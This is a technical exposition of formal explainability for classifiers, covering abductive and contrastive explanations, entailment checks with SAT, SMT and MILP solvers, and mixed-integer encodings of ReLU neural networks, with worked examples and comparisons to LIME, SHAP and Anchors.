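# Formal explanations of classifiers from constraint encodings and entailment oracles

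## What a formal explanation of a prediction is

A formal explanation of a machine-learning prediction is a set of input features whose values logically guarantee that prediction. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application with twenty entries. If the applicant's income and outstanding debt guarantee rejection whatever the other eighteen entries contain, then those two entries are a formal explanation of the rejection. A few test cases cannot establish this guarantee, because it covers every possible combination of the other entries, including those no applicant has submitted. Research on such explanations is called "formal explainable AI" or "logic-based explainability". It is a small part of explainable AI, whose most widely used tools instead derive explanations from the model's outputs on a sample of inputs.

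### The classifier and the instance

A classifier takes m features as input, and N = {1, …, m} is the set of their indices. Each feature i takes values from a set Dᵢ, which may hold categories, integers or real numbers. The input domain D = D₁ × … × Dₘ contains every combination of feature values to consider when checking an explanation. The classifier is a function κ that assigns one class from a finite set to every point in D. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is a point in D and c = κ(v) is the class κ assigns to it.

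These definitions do not depend on how the model computes its answer. A decision tree and a neural network that agree on every input in D compute the same function, so they have the same explanations. Nor do the definitions depend on whether the answer is right. A mistaken diagnosis has formal explanations just as a correct one does, because the explanation concerns the model's behaviour and not the patient's illness.

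A classifier with three Boolean features is enough to show all the main ideas:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃)

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The classifier outputs 0 on (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (0,1,0), and 1 on the other five inputs. The instance to explain is the input (1,1,1) with class 1.

### Abductive explanations

A set of features S is a sufficient set if fixing those features at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are:

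∀x ∈ D. [∀i ∈ S. xᵢ = vᵢ] → κ(x) = c

Much of the literature calls such a set a "weak abductive explanation". To show that a set is not sufficient, one needs only a single counterexample, meaning an input that agrees with the instance on S and receives another class. The set N of all features is always sufficient, since it leaves only the instance itself to check, but it is useless as an explanation. The interesting sets are those with nothing to spare. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed:

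S is sufficient, and no proper subset S′ ⊊ S is sufficient.

With three features there are eight sets to try on the example.

| Features fixed at 1 | Inputs left to check | Counterexample | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | (0,0,0) | not sufficient |
| {1} | 4 | none | abductive explanation |
| {2} | 4 | (0,1,0) | not sufficient |
| {3} | 4 | (0,0,1) | not sufficient |
| {1,2} | 2 | none | sufficient, but {1} is enough |
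| {1,3} | 2 | none | sufficient, but {1} is enough |
| {2,3} | 2 | none | abductive explanation |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | none | sufficient, but reducible |

The prediction therefore has two abductive explanations, {1} and {2,3}. Both are irreducible, but only {1} is a smallest explanation, meaning one with the fewest features possible. Irreducible and smallest explanations differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. The table also shows that a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, since the larger set leaves fewer inputs to check. Trying to remove each feature on its own is therefore enough to confirm that a sufficient set is irreducible.

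The explanation {1} means that features 2 and 3 are unnecessary once x₁ = 1. The classifier still uses them, and together their values would have forced the same class without feature 1. Predictions commonly have several explanations in less artificial cases too. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a small model that decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first-time application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. An applicant with all four is admitted, and the decision has three abductive explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and grades. The same paper explains how a classifier recognised one member of the US Congress as a Republican from 16 votes, a prediction with 30 abductive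 explanations, the shortest of which used nine votes.

Explanations also depend on the input domain. Suppose that x₂ can only be 1. Then f reduces to x₁ ∨ x₃, and the abductive explanations of the same prediction become {1} and {3}. The explanations change because fewer inputs could serve as counterexamples, even though the model and the instance are the same. A statement that some features "guarantee" a class is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the domain.

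### Contrastive explanations

People often ask why a decision went one way and not another. A rejected loan applicant may care less about what sealed the rejection than about what would have to differ for an approval. The formal counterpart starts from a set of features Y that may change while all the others stay fixed. The question is whether some change of this kind alters the class:

∃x ∈ D. [∀i ∈ N∖Y. xᵢ = vᵢ] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

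A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is an irreducible set Y that satisfies this formula. In the example, {1,2} satisfies it because setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 while holding x₃ at 1 gives the input (0,0,1), which has class 0. The set is irreducible because changing x₁ alone gives (0,1,1) and changing x₂ alone gives (1,0,1), both of which still have class 1. By the same reasoning, {1,3} is the other contrastive explanation. The set {2,3} fails because the class stays 1 whenever x₁ = 1.

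The table above gives these answers, because a set Y can alter the prediction exactly when the features outside Y do not form a sufficient set. Fixing only feature 3 or only feature 2 was not sufficient, so {1,2} and {1,3}, respectively, can alter the prediction.

An abductive explanation quantifies over all inputs that share certain values with the instance, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only one input as a witness. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) stress in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that a contrastive explanation therefore enables a change of class without guaranteeing it. If a feature has many values, some changes to it may flip the prediction and others may leave it unchanged. With more than two classes, the definition also allows a change to any class other than c, so it does not by itself show an applicant how to reach a particular outcome.

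Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and removing any feature from it would break this property. In the example, the abductive explanations {1} and {2,3} each share a feature with both contrastive explanations, {1,2} and {1,3}, while neither {2} nor {3} does. The same relation holds with the two kinds of explanation swapped. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this for classifiers in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, and algorithms that list all explanations of a prediction rely on it.

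### Entailment and prime implicants

Checking every row of a table quickly becomes impossible. Thirty Boolean features give more than a billion inputs, and a single real-valued feature gives infinitely many. Logic provides a way to prove the universal claim without checking each input.

A formula A entails a formula B, written A ⊨ B, if every assignment of values that makes A true also makes B true. Equivalently, A ∧ ¬B has no solution, where ¬ means "not". To check whether x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 force class 1 in the example, we look for a solution of x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬f. There is none, so {2,3} is sufficient. The formula x₂ ∧ ¬f does have a solution, (0,1,0), which is the counterexample listed for {2}. Whenever an entailment fails, such a solution gives a concrete input that shows why.

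The sets that pass this test correspond to an older notion in Boolean logic, the prime implicant. An implicant of a Boolean function is a conjunction of conditions on single variables that entails the function, and it is prime if dropping any condition destroys the entailment. The prime implicants of f are x₁ and x₂ ∧ x₃. Both agree with the input (1,1,1), so {1} and {2,3} are both explanations there. At (1,0,1) only x₁ agrees with the input, so {1} is the only explanation. For an input with class 0, the relevant prime implicants are those of ¬f. The prediction at (0,0,1) has the explanation {1,2} because x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 rule out both ways of reaching class 1.

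The word "abductive" comes from abduction, the inference from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, put the explanation of predictions in this form. The observation is the predicted class, and the available hypotheses are the statements xᵢ = vᵢ that describe the instance. A set of constraints F, the encoding, describes the classifier. The task is to pick an irreducible set of hypotheses C such that

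C ∧ F ⊨ (class = c).

This is equivalent to C ⊨ (F → class = c), so the abductive explanations are the prime implicants of the formula F → (class = c) that agree with the instance. This account improves on the purely Boolean one because C and F can involve integers and real numbers.

### What the solvers decide

Three families of general-purpose solver can answer such questions.

A SAT solver takes a propositional formula, built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some assignment makes it true. If so, it returns one such assignment. A SAT solver is sufficient for the Boolean example.

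A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides the same question for formulas whose basic statements may concern numbers or other data, such as 2a + 3b ≤ 7. A fixed theory, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers, determines what these statements mean. Some theories, such as nonlinear arithmetic with functions like sine, are too expressive for any algorithm to decide every case.

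A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver takes linear inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a linear expression to minimise. It determines whether any assignment satisfies all the inequalities and, if a minimum exists, finds an assignment that attains it. Variables restricted to 0 and 1 can express on-off conditions, so the inequalities can describe a model with branches.

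All three problems are hard in the worst case. SAT is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, argues that people too readily conclude from this that the problems are hopeless in practice, and points to two decades of rapid progress in solvers. This is a fair point about solvers in general, but how large a machine-learning model they can handle is an empirical question.

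### Where the approach came from

The current line of work dates from 2018 and 2019. Shih and colleagues defined "PI-explanations" (short for prime-implicant) and computed them by first compiling a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram. Ignatiev and colleagues objected that the compiled diagram can grow exponentially and that the technique was specific to one kind of model. They left the model as constraints and used a solver to check entailment. Their paper came out in late 2018 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. Both papers explain a prediction by the same sets of features, which later authors also call "sufficient reasons". The formal definition of contrastive explanations followed in 2020.

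### Explaining a model from its answers alone

Most users of explainable AI meet a different kind of tool, which sends inputs to the model and examines only the outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the oldest of the three best-known tools of this kind. LIME generates altered versions of the instance, for example by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear model with few terms, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance.

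SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), assigns each feature a score based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The payoff of a set of features S is the model's expected output when those features keep the instance's values. A feature's score is its average contribution to this payoff over all orders in which the features could join. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so the general-purpose version estimates them by a weighted linear regression on the model's outputs. In the Boolean example, with all eight inputs equally likely, the exact scores are 5/24 for x₁ and 2/24 each for x₂ and x₃. They add up to 3/8, the gap between the prediction and the average output of 5/8. SHAP guarantees this equality, among other properties. But one cannot tell from the scores that x₁ alone forces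 the class, or that x₂ and x₃ do so only together.

Anchors comes closest to a sufficient set. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a search for a rule, such as "the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad'", under which the prediction stays the same with probability at least 0.95. This probability depends on how the instance is perturbed, and the algorithm estimates it by sampling. Even if the estimate were exact, the rule could have exceptions. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one of five Boolean features is 1, and all 32 inputs are equally likely. For an instance of class 1, the empty rule, which fixes no features, is right on 31 of the 32 inputs, or about 97%, so it qualifies as an anchor. It is not a sufficient set, because the input with five zeros gets class 0. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports experiments in which no more than 25%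 of the explanations from Anchors and a similar tool were sufficient.

### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Both camps have described their methods as model-agnostic, but they mean different things by it. Ribeiro and colleagues used the term in 2016 to mean that the explainer must "treat the original model as a black box". LIME never looks inside the model, so it works on anything that returns an answer, including a commercial service whose internals are secret.

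Ignatiev and colleagues also called their method model-agnostic. It requires complete knowledge of the model, but the procedure that searches for the explanation does not depend on the model. This procedure runs entailment checks and acts on the results, and it works unchanged whether the constraints describe a neural network or a decision tree. For example, *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) applies the 2019 procedure to both a linear support vector classifier, which separates two classes by a weighted sum of the features, and a neural network.

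The group has since dropped this usage. Its 2020 paper lists LIME, SHAP and Anchors as model-agnostic and its own explanations as "model-based". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls an explanation "model-aware" if it comes from a logical representation of the model and "model-agnostic" if it comes from a sample of the model's behaviour. "Black-box" is clearer for an explainer that only sends queries, and "model-independent" for a procedure that accepts any model supplied as constraints. Unlike LIME, a model-independent procedure requires someone to first write the model as constraints, in a language for which a solver can answer entailment queries.

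## The encoding and the oracle that the method requires

The procedure that Ignatiev and colleagues published in 2019 uses an encoding of the model and an oracle. The encoding, F, is a set of constraints whose solutions are exactly the model's input-output pairs. The oracle is a solver that decides whether F and some fixed feature values together force the prediction.

### From entailment to unsatisfiability

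Let F be the encoding of the classifier, C the conjunction of the fixed feature values, and E the statement that the output is the class to explain. The features in C form a sufficient set exactly when C ∧ F ⊨ E. This entailment fails only if some assignment makes C and F true and E false, so the solver looks for a solution of C ∧ F ∧ ¬E. If there is none, the set is sufficient.

Any solution is a counterexample. It satisfies F, so it pairs a real input with the model's output. It satisfies C, so the input agrees with the instance on the fixed features, and it satisfies ¬E, so the predicted class is different.

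A small model from the 2019 paper shows the query at work on an infinite domain. The model takes two integers, i₁ and i₂, and outputs class 2 if both are at most 0 and class 1 otherwise. Its encoding uses three extra variables with values 0 and 1:

- z₁ = 1 exactly when i₁ ≤ 0, and z₂ = 1 exactly when i₂ ≤ 0.
- z₃ = 1 exactly when z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.
- The output o is 1 if z₃ = 1, and 2 if z₃ = 0.

The instance is (3, 2) with class 1. To test whether i₁ alone is sufficient, the solver receives these constraints together with i₁ = 3 and o ≠ 1. Setting i₁ = 3 forces z₁ = 0, so z₁ + z₂ is at most 1 whatever z₂ is. Hence z₃ = 1 and o = 1, which contradicts o ≠ 1, so i₁ is sufficient. This single query covers every integer value of i₂. If neither input is fixed, the solver finds a counterexample such as i₁ = i₂ = 0.

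The same query connects explanations to the problem of finding a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) in automated reasoning. F and ¬E are hard constraints, which must stay, and the fixed values xᵢ = vᵢ are soft constraints, which a procedure may remove. Together they have no solution. An MUS is an irreducible set of soft constraints that still has no solution when combined with the hard ones. Létoffé and colleagues point out that finding an abductive explanation amounts to finding an MUS. For the classifier x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) at (1,1,1), the two MUSes are {x₁ = 1} and {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1}. Algorithms for finding MUSes existed long before anyone applied them to classifiers. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, notes that the number of solver calls needed to find one MUS grows at most linearly with the number of constraints.

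### The abduction problem and its consistency condition

In the abduction problem behind an explanation, the hypotheses are the statements xᵢ = vᵢ, E is the observation (or "manifestation") and F is the background theory. The chosen hypotheses must be consistent with F and, together with F, must entail E.

Abduction needs the consistency condition because a contradiction entails everything. If the hypotheses included both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, choosing the two together would "explain" any class. This cannot happen here, since each hypothesis states a value of the same instance v. The encoding F has a solution in which the input is v and the output is c. That solution satisfies every hypothesis, so F is consistent with any subset of them, and the procedure only has to check entailment.

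The argument depends on a correct encoding. If a mistake leaves F with no solutions, every entailment holds vacuously, and the procedure discards every feature and returns the empty set. One solver call before the search can detect this error by checking whether F has a solution at the instance.

### What the encoding must satisfy

Létoffé and colleagues state two conditions on F. For every input x, F must have at least one solution with input x and output κ(x), and it must have no solution with input x and any other output. Auxiliary variables such as z₁ may take more than one value for the same input, as long as the class is unique.

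Violating the first condition is more dangerous than violating the second. If F has no solution for some input, the solver cannot find that input as a counterexample, and the procedure may declare a set sufficient when it is not. If F instead allows a wrong class for some input, the solver may return a counterexample that the real model classifies as c, and the procedure then keeps a feature it could have dropped. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it may be reducible. In a bad case, even the full set of features fails the test.

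An encoding that allows behaviour the model doesn't have is therefore a safe compromise when the model is hard to express exactly. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use this compromise for activation functions, the non-linear functions that a network's neurons apply. Their framework encodes a function exactly if it is made of straight line segments and encloses any other function between linear bounds.

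Ties between classes are easy to encode incorrectly. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues use a small example network with two output values, o₁ and o₂, that predicts class 1 if o₁ ≥ o₂ and class 2 otherwise. For a prediction of class 2, ¬E must be o₁ ≥ o₂. With the strict inequality o₁ > o₂, the query would exclude inputs with equal outputs, although the network assigns them to class 1.

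The constraints must also state the input domain, and they should match the model's arithmetic. Most encodings of neural networks treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, although computers round them. Solvers can also reason about rounded (floating-point) numbers, but Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues warn that sound solving is much harder with them. A proof from a real-number encoding strictly applies only to an idealised network, and the deployed network could behave differently on an input very close to the boundary between two classes.

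### What the oracle must offer

The oracle must be sound, meaning that every answer it gives is right, and complete, meaning that it answers every query in finite time and never returns "unknown". A solver that stops at a time limit without an answer is not complete, and the procedure can then preserve the guarantee only by keeping the feature being tested.

If the oracle returns a solution, users can easily check it by running the model on that input and seeing whether the class changes. If the oracle's answer is that no solution exists, there is no input to run, so an independent check requires a proof that another program can verify.

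The simplest explanation procedure uses only the oracle's yes-or-no answer. Others also need the counterexample. For example, the 2019 procedure for smallest explanations checks which features changed value and uses this to choose the next set of features to test.

It also helps if the oracle can add and remove constraints between calls. Consecutive queries share F and ¬E and differ only in a few fixed values, so a solver that stays loaded can reuse much of its earlier work. Ignatiev and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving dedicated neural-network verifiers out of their 2019 experiments, though they knew these were more efficient. They used general SMT solvers and a commercial MILP solver instead, with the same explanation procedure. Incremental access affects only speed, not the validity of the answers. Ignatiev and colleagues expected verifiers to fit the method "with no conceptual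 modification", and later tools for large networks do use them.

### Adding features preserves sufficiency

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. This follows from the reduction, because if T contains S, the query for T is the query for S with extra conditions, and extra conditions cannot create a solution. This property, monotonicity, also means that if T is not sufficient, none of its subsets is, and the same counterexample proves this for all of them.

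The algorithms for computing explanations rely on this monotonicity. A procedure that starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time needs to test each feature only once, because if it cannot drop a feature now, it cannot drop it later, when fewer features remain. A single pass of m queries replaces a search through 2ᵐ subsets. In searches for smallest explanations, each counterexample eliminates a set and all its subsets at once. Létoffé and colleagues apply monotonicity to SHAP. They replace its payoff with one that is 1 for a sufficient set and 0 otherwise, so adding features never lowers the payoff.

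The 95% condition behind Anchors is not monotone. In the earlier example, where any one of five Boolean features is enough for class 1, the empty rule passes with about 97%. For the instance (1,0,0,0,0), fixing x₂ = 0 leaves 16 inputs, of which 15 have class 1, so the longer rule fails with 93.75%.

A one-pass deletion returns a reducible set here. It starts from all five features and first tries to drop feature 1. Fixing the other four features at 0 leaves two inputs, only one of which has class 1, so it keeps feature 1. It then drops the other four and returns {1}. But the empty rule also passes, so feature 1 is unnecessary. Feature 1 could not be dropped while the other features were fixed, but it could be dropped once they were gone. Monotonicity would have ruled this out.

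### Replacing "same class" with "similar output"

Nothing in the reduction or in the proof of monotonicity requires the output to be a class. Both need only a yes-or-no condition on each input. Marques-Silva made this explicit in 2024 with a similarity predicate σ(x), which is true when the model's output on x counts as the same as its output on the instance. For a classifier, σ(x) means κ(x) = κ(v). For a regression model ρ, which outputs a number, it means

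|ρ(x) − ρ(v)| ≤ δ,

where the user chooses the tolerance δ. A set of features is then sufficient if fixing it guarantees σ(x). In the query, only E changes: ¬E now states that the output is either greater than ρ(v) + δ or less than ρ(v) − δ. The same device can treat several classes as equivalent, for example if an applicant cares only whether the answer is a rejection.

Létoffé and colleagues give a regression example with two features, each between −1/2 and 3/2. The model outputs

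- x₁ if x₁ ≥ 1/2;
- x₂ + 1 if x₁ < 1/2 and x₂ ≥ 1/2;
- x₂ − 2 if both are below 1/2.

The chosen δ is below 1/4. At the instance (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever x₂ is, so {1} is sufficient. Fixing only x₂ = 1 is not sufficient, because the output is 2 when x₁ = 0. Therefore, {1} is the only abductive explanation.

The answer depends on δ. If δ = 1, then {2} is also sufficient, because with x₂ = 1 the output lies between 1/2 and 3/2 when x₁ ≥ 1/2 and equals 2 otherwise, so it is never more than 1 away from the original. The empty set still fails, since the input (0, 0) gives −2. The prediction now has two explanations, although the model and instance are the same. An explanation of a regression model therefore has to include its tolerance as well as its domain.

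### How general the method is

Ignatiev and colleagues describe their approach as "perfectly general". They argue that most existing models can, at least conceptually, be written in first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with functions, relations and quantifiers over arbitrary objects. If first-order logic is not enough for a model, second-order or higher-order logic could be used, though the researchers acknowledge that this may cause problems with decidability and scalability.

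Marques-Silva notes in a 2022 survey that validity in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is true under all interpretations. A systematic search for proofs will eventually confirm any valid formula, but it may run forever on one that is not valid. An explanation procedure built on such a search could confirm that some features are removable and then run forever on the first feature that the prediction needs. SMT solvers avoid the problem when they work in a decidable theory such as linear arithmetic. In an undecidable theory, the requirement of a complete oracle cannot be met, however natural the encoding is.

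Undecidability can be avoided, however, because a classifier that runs on a computer reads a finite number of bits. If it always halts and is deterministic, a Boolean circuit can compute the same answer, and a SAT solver can in principle decide every query about that circuit. (If the model draws random numbers, the encoding can treat them as additional inputs.) The claim of generality is therefore true of almost any classifier, but it is little guide to which models one can explain in practice, because the circuit may be enormous and the solver may be too slow. In the 2019 experiments, SMT solvers failed to explain a single image of a handwritten digit within an hour. The networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, and the encoding was exact.

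### The dispute over the word "abduction"

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, object that "the term abduction is misused" for abductive explanations. In the program-verification tradition they draw on, abduction may return any formula that is consistent with the theory and entails the observation, whereas an abductive explanation is always a conjunction of conditions xᵢ = vᵢ taken from one instance.

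Létoffé and colleagues answer this in an appendix. They start from a 1995 definition in which the hypotheses form a given list. They add to the encoding a hypothesis hᵢ for each feature, which is true exactly when xᵢ = vᵢ, and a single variable o, which is true exactly when the class is the one to explain. A set of hypotheses then solves the abduction problem exactly when the corresponding features are sufficient, so abductive explanations are an instance of logic-based abduction.

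The reply is valid within its own framing, but it does not contradict the observation behind the objection. Abductive explanations solve an abduction problem that permits only a few hypotheses, and permitting a wider range of hypotheses would allow more solutions. Later papers from the same group as Labbaf describe these explanations as "special cases" of abduction, which concedes the point about terminology.

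Labbaf and colleagues also call abductive explanations "primarily sample-based", which is misleading. Each explanation is computed for one instance, but its guarantee covers every input that shares the fixed values, sampled or not. They are right that the explanations occupy "zero-volume spaces" when features are real-valued. An explanation that fixes a patient's cholesterol at 233.4 applies to almost no other patient.

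### Space explanations

Labbaf and colleagues propose dropping the restriction. They define a space explanation of class c as any formula φ over the features such that every input satisfying φ receives class c. This definition, from 2025, admits contradictions such as x₁ < 0 ∧ x₁ > 0, which meet the condition vacuously for every class. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues fix this in 2026 by requiring φ to have a solution. Abductive explanations are automatically consistent, but consistency has to be required explicitly once φ can be any formula.

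The example network from *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* shows what the extra freedom offers. It has three features between 0 and 4. With ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

and it predicts class 1 exactly when h₁ ≥ 4h₂. The instance (1, 1, 3) has class 1, and {1,3} is an abductive explanation. With x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, the second neuron receives x₂ − 4, which is never positive, so h₂ = 0. This explanation covers only the inputs on a single line. But the same reasoning works whenever x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, and that inequality is a space explanation. It covers (4, 4, 0), for instance, which shares neither x₁ nor x₃ with the instance.

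Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas with Craig interpolation. They fix all the features at the instance's values and have the solver prove that the class cannot differ. The solver then uses the proof to extract an interpolant, a formula that follows from the instance's values, rules out every other class given the encoding, and mentions only the input features. In linear arithmetic, such a proof multiplies inequalities by non-negative numbers and adds them to reach a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Adding only the multiplied inequalities that come from the instance gives the interpolant. In the example, x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3 add up to x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4.

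This uses the same encoding but needs a different oracle. One query is enough, so there is no need for fast incremental access, but the solver has to produce a proof and derive interpolants from it. Labbaf and colleagues compared the results on a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They included interval explanations, which allow each feature a range of values. The averages per patient were:

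| Kind of explanation | Solver calls | Features no longer held at one value | Conditions in the explanation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 13 | 38% | 8.1 | 0.08 |
| Interval | 40.4 | 79% | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| Space | 1 | 100% | 51.0 | 0.04 |

The space explanations were the fastest to compute and left no feature fixed, but they were far longer, and each condition may combine many features. Removing conditions until no more could be removed cut the average from 51 to 6.4 and raised the time to about 8 seconds. On larger networks, this reduction ran out of time. In direct comparisons, the space and interval explanations each covered inputs that the other did not, so the space explanations were not simply more general.

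Deep networks are also difficult to explain. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues report that the original method never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four hidden layers. They fix some or all neurons in advance as on or off, according to each neuron's state at the instance, which leaves the solver fewer branches to search. To keep the guarantee, they add these states to the explanation as conditions. The new method explained deeper networks than the original could, but its formulas can take up megabytes, compared with kilobytes for conventional abductive explanations, so readers need a picture or some other summary to use them.

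## Writing a neural network as constraints

Ignatiev and colleagues took their encoding of neural networks from operations research. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, had used it to search for small changes to an image that make a network misread a digit. The encoding is for networks whose neurons apply ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). A layer with input x first computes Ax + b, where A is the weight matrix and b the bias vector, and then replaces every negative entry with 0. The first step is linear and can be given to a MILP solver unchanged, so only the second step needs extra variables.

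### One neuron

Let t be one neuron's entry of Ax + b. Fischetti and Jo split t into a positive part y, which is the neuron's output, and a negative part s:

t = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

If t = −2, the intended values are y = 0 and s = 2. But y = 1 and s = 3 also satisfy the constraints, as does any pair obtained by adding the same positive amount to both intended values. The constraints do not ensure that either y or s is 0, as required. Minimising y + s would not help, because the solver could lower the sum by choosing a different input.

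Fischetti and Jo instead add a variable z with values 0 and 1, and two indicator constraints, which apply only when z has the stated value:

- z = 1 → y ≤ 0
- z = 0 → s ≤ 0

This encoding is exact. If z = 1, then y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 give y = 0, so t = −s ≤ 0 and ReLU(t) = 0 = y. If z = 0, then s = 0 by the same reasoning, so t = y ≥ 0 and ReLU(t) = t = y. Every solution therefore has the correct output. Every t also has a solution, so no input is lost: z = 1, y = 0, s = −t if t ≤ 0, and z = 0, y = t, s = 0 if t ≥ 0. The encoding therefore meets both conditions from the previous section.

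In a deeper network, each layer's outputs y become the next layer's inputs. Fixing the network's input determines all the outputs, layer by layer. It also determines every z, except where a neuron has t = 0 and either value works. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes that the encoding has one binary variable per hidden neuron, so its size grows linearly with the network. But the number of on-off combinations can double with each added neuron.

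### A layer worked in full

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a layer of two neurons, whose weights are A = [2, −1; 1, 1] and whose biases are b = [−1, 1]. It becomes a small classifier if we read the two outputs as the scores of class 1 and class 2 and let both inputs range from 0 to 3. The constraints are:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3
- 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y₁ − s₁
- x₁ + x₂ + 1 = y₂ − s₂
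- z₁ = 1 → y₁ ≤ 0, and z₁ = 0 → s₁ ≤ 0
- z₂ = 1 → y₂ ≤ 0, and z₂ = 0 → s₂ ≤ 0
- y₁, y₂, s₁, s₂ ≥ 0, and z₁, z₂ ∈ {0, 1}

At the instance (1, 1), the first equation has 0 on the left, so y₁ = s₁ = 0 and z₁ can take either value. The second has 3 on the left, so y₂ = 3, s₂ = 0 and z₂ = 0. The scores are 0 and 3, so the network predicts class 2.

Class 1 wins when y₁ > y₂. Since y₂ is always at least 1, y₁ must be positive, so it equals 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the condition becomes x₁ > 2x₂ + 2. Within the domain, this leaves a triangle with corners (2, 0), (3, 0) and (3, ½). At (3, 0), for example, the scores are 5 and 4. A query that fixes no features therefore has a solution, so the empty set is not sufficient for class 2.

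### Big-M constraints and neuron bounds

One can also write the on-off condition as ordinary linear inequalities, called big-M constraints. They require known bounds l ≤ t ≤ u, with l negative and u positive:

y ≤ u(1 − z) and s ≤ −l·z.

When z = 1, the first inequality forces y = 0 and the second has no effect, because s never exceeds −l. When z = 0, the second inequality forces s = 0 and the first has no effect. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use an equivalent form without s in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

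In the worked layer, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 lies between −4 and 5, so the first neuron has the constraints y₁ ≤ 5(1 − z₁) and s₁ ≤ 4z₁. The second neuron's value, x₁ + x₂ + 1, lies between 1 and 7 and so is never negative. The single equation y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 therefore replaces all the constraints that involve s₂ and z₂. A neuron that stays on, or stays off, across the whole domain is called stable and needs no binary variable.

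A bound that is too tight makes the encoding wrong. If u were set to 3 instead of 5 for the first neuron, the encoding would exclude every input with y₁ > 3, including every input where class 1 has the higher score. The solver would then find no input where class 1 scores higher, and the explanation procedure would report that the prediction depends on no features.

Loose bounds leave the encoding correct but slow the solver. MILP solvers first let z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier, "relaxed" problem. They then split the problem into branches with z = 0 and z = 1 where necessary, and discard a branch once its relaxed problem has no solution. When t = 0, the true output y is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow y to reach 20/9 (about 2.2) with bounds of −4 and 5, and 50 with bounds of −100 and 100. Looser constraints let the solver discard fewer branches, so it has to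 explore more of them.

The fastest way to find bounds is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of the previous layer. It ignores that neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs, so its errors build up. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, show that such bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. They also tried a slower technique that solves two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound. Across 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers, this cut the distance between the bounds to about 54% of the original on average. Solving time fell to 57% of the original, though few additional problems finished within the five-minute limit.

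Fischetti and Jo saw a larger effect on digit-recognition networks, also allowing five minutes per problem. Tightening the bounds raised the share of problems solved from 24% to 98% for a network with 54 hidden neurons, and from 7% to 67% for one with 70.

Tjeng and colleagues found that solving time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. They compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLU neurons each, allowing every pixel to change by at most 0.1. The network with an average of 121 possibly unstable neurons took 3.5 seconds per image, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. Queries for abductive explanations are harder because each free feature ranges over its whole domain, which leaves fewer neurons stable.

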